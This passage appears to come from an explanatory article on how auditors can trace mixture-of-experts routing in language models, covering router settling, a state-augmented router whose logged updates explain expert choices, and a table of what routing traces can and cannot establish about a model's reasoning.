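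Yoon and colleagues connect this with early settling. Training measures the prediction error only for the experts the router selected, so it doesn't show whether another set would have done better on the same token. Load balancing can send more tokens to a rarely used expert, but it doesn't compare the results. Training can therefore keep refining an early choice of experts even if a better one exists. This applies to OLMoE too. The scores of its unselected experts receive a gradient, but that gradient doesn't depend on what those experts would have produced.

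To test whether better choices were possible, the researchers retrained only the final layer's router to favor expert sets that had worked better. This slightly raised the chance of solving competition problems within a given number of attempts in both models tested. The gain shows that some errors come from the routing, but the gap on the most uncertain tokens didn't shrink.

Earlier research found that a few uncertain tokens often decide whether a solution succeeds. Yoon and colleagues define uncertainty differently and don't test whether the tokens they identify also have this effect. If they do, the routing trace would be least informative at the tokens an auditor most wants to examine. It would show which experts processed each token, but several other sets of experts might have worked equally well or better.

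### A router that logs its own history

A developer could also build a model whose routing is easier to trace. Javat and Kazakov gave each token a second list of 128 numbers, called the state, which the routers can use but the experts can't. The router's scores become

z = Wₓ x + Wₛ s

where x is the usual hidden state and s is the new state. After each layer, the model adds a small learned update to s, and the program records it. Since s is the sum of all earlier updates, the log shows exactly how much each one contributed to a later choice between two experts.

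Suppose expert 4's row of Wₛ minus expert 9's row is (0.4, 0.2). Layer 1 adds (1, 0) to the state and layer 2 adds (0, −0.5). Layer 1 raises expert 4's score relative to expert 9's by 0.4, and layer 2 lowers it by 0.1, for a net gain of 0.3. If the hidden state contributes 0.5 in favour of expert 9, the router still scores expert 9 higher, so the 0.3 in the log is correct but doesn't explain the choice.

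Javat and Kazakov therefore describe the log as "not a complete causal explanation of routing". It also doesn't show what the updates mean. Layer 1 could have pushed the router towards expert 4 because of a word, a topic or a step in the reasoning.

The routers used the state. In two small model families with 16 experts per layer, removing the state's contribution changed which pair of experts the routers selected in 88% of decisions in one family and 70% in the other. The design increased computation by less than 1% and hardly affected text prediction.

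The log was less reliable at showing which updates mattered most. The researchers removed updates one at a time, let the model recompute everything that followed, and compared the effects with the logged contributions. The rank correlations were 0.37 in one family and 0.82 in the other. Multiplying each update by the gradient, which accounts for how sensitive later layers are to it, raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.89. An auditor could use the log to find candidate updates, then remove them to test their effects.

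### From a trace to a claim about reasoning

Suppose an auditor claims that a model was checking its result during a passage that reads like an ordinary derivation, because several experts labelled "checking" were active. Stable routing supports each part of this argument but isn't enough to establish any of them.

| What the auditor must show | What stable routing contributes | What it can't show | What else is needed |
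|---|---|---|---|
| The labels still apply to this version of the model | The experts probably still receive similar tokens | That they still do the same thing with them, or that the labels ever covered most of their uses | Repeat the labelling test on this version, using ordinary passages |
| The trace contains a signal beyond the tokens | A difference from older traces is less likely to come from training changes | That the signal reflects reasoning and not wording or earlier context | Match the tokens, and compare with a strong predictor that reads the text |
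| The routing affects the reasoning | The same edit can target the same experts in later versions | That the edit works through the function in the label | Compare with random experts chosen in the same way, and vary what the replacement routing encodes |

The first row is about stability during training, but differences between runs of the same model also matter if only one or two of the "checking" experts were active.

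For the second row, the auditor needs a routing rule that stays fixed between versions but still responds to context within each one, so more stability isn't always better.

In the third row, the type of edit has to match the claim. If suppressing the experts makes the model miss an arithmetic error that it would otherwise correct, they help find that error. To show that they help with checking in particular, the auditor would also need evidence that the model can still do the arithmetic when the experts are suppressed. To show that the model relies on what the routing encodes about the error, the auditor would need a test like that of Du and colleagues, with replacement routing from both correct and incorrect steps.
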